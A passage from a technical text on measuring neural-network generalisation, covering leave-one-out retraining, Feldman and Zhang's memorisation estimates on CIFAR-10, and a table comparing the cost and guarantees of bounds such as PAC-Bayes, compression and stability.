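### Retraining with and without a sample

One can measure average stability directly by removing a sample, retraining and checking how much the loss on that sample changes. Doing this once for every training image in CIFAR-10 would take 50,000 runs. A reliable measurement would take more, because two runs that differ only in their random seed can give different predictions for a difficult image, and a single pair of runs cannot separate this from the effect of removing the sample.

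In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) made the measurement feasible by training thousands of networks on random subsets, each containing 70% of the data. For each sample, they compared the accuracy on that sample of networks that had trained on it and networks that had not. With 2,000 runs, about 1,400 networks train on a given sample and 600 do not, so the difference in accuracy has a standard error of at most about 0.025.

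The average of this difference over all samples must equal the expected gap between training and test accuracy when training on 70% of the data, just as average replace-one stability equals the expected generalisation gap. If only the average matters, a single training run with held-out data can estimate it with far less computation.

Retraining adds information about individual samples. Feldman and Zhang found that memorised samples, those whose predictions depend on their being in the training set, significantly improve accuracy on new data. Many are unusual examples that resemble a few test images. Removing them would make the remaining training set look more stable and could shrink the generalisation gap, but it would raise test error. A small response to individual samples is therefore not always desirable when the aim is a low expected loss.

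### What the measures cost

The table includes an ordinary test set for comparison. With 10,000 independent test images, Hoeffding's inequality puts the trained network's true error within 1.2 percentage points of its test error at 95% confidence.

| Measure | Cost for one network | Guarantee or correlate | Separates true from random labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local learning coefficient | Sampling around the weights; 2,100 steps per checkpoint in the grokking study | Correlate | Not established; it fell as networks moved from memorising to generalising |
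| Langevin information bound | Gradient forecasts at every step, averaged over runs | Guarantee for the average gap of noisy training | Possible, since it depends on the data |
| Virtual-noise bound for SGD | The same, plus the effect of noise on the loss | Guarantee for the average gap if both terms are bounded; a correlate when estimated from a few runs | Possible, but often too loose |
| PAC-Bayes with a learned prior | One run for the prior and one for the posterior | Guarantee for a network with noisy weights | Yes, when the bound on true labels is below the error on random ones |
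| Compression bound | Training or rounding to a short description | Guarantee for the compressed network | Yes, under the same condition |
| Uniform stability | No finite number of runs suffices; it needs a proof | Guarantee | No |
| Average replace-one stability | Hundreds to thousands of runs for individual samples | Equal to the expected gap | Yes, by restating the gap |
| Test set | One evaluation on held-out data | Guarantee for the trained network | Yes |
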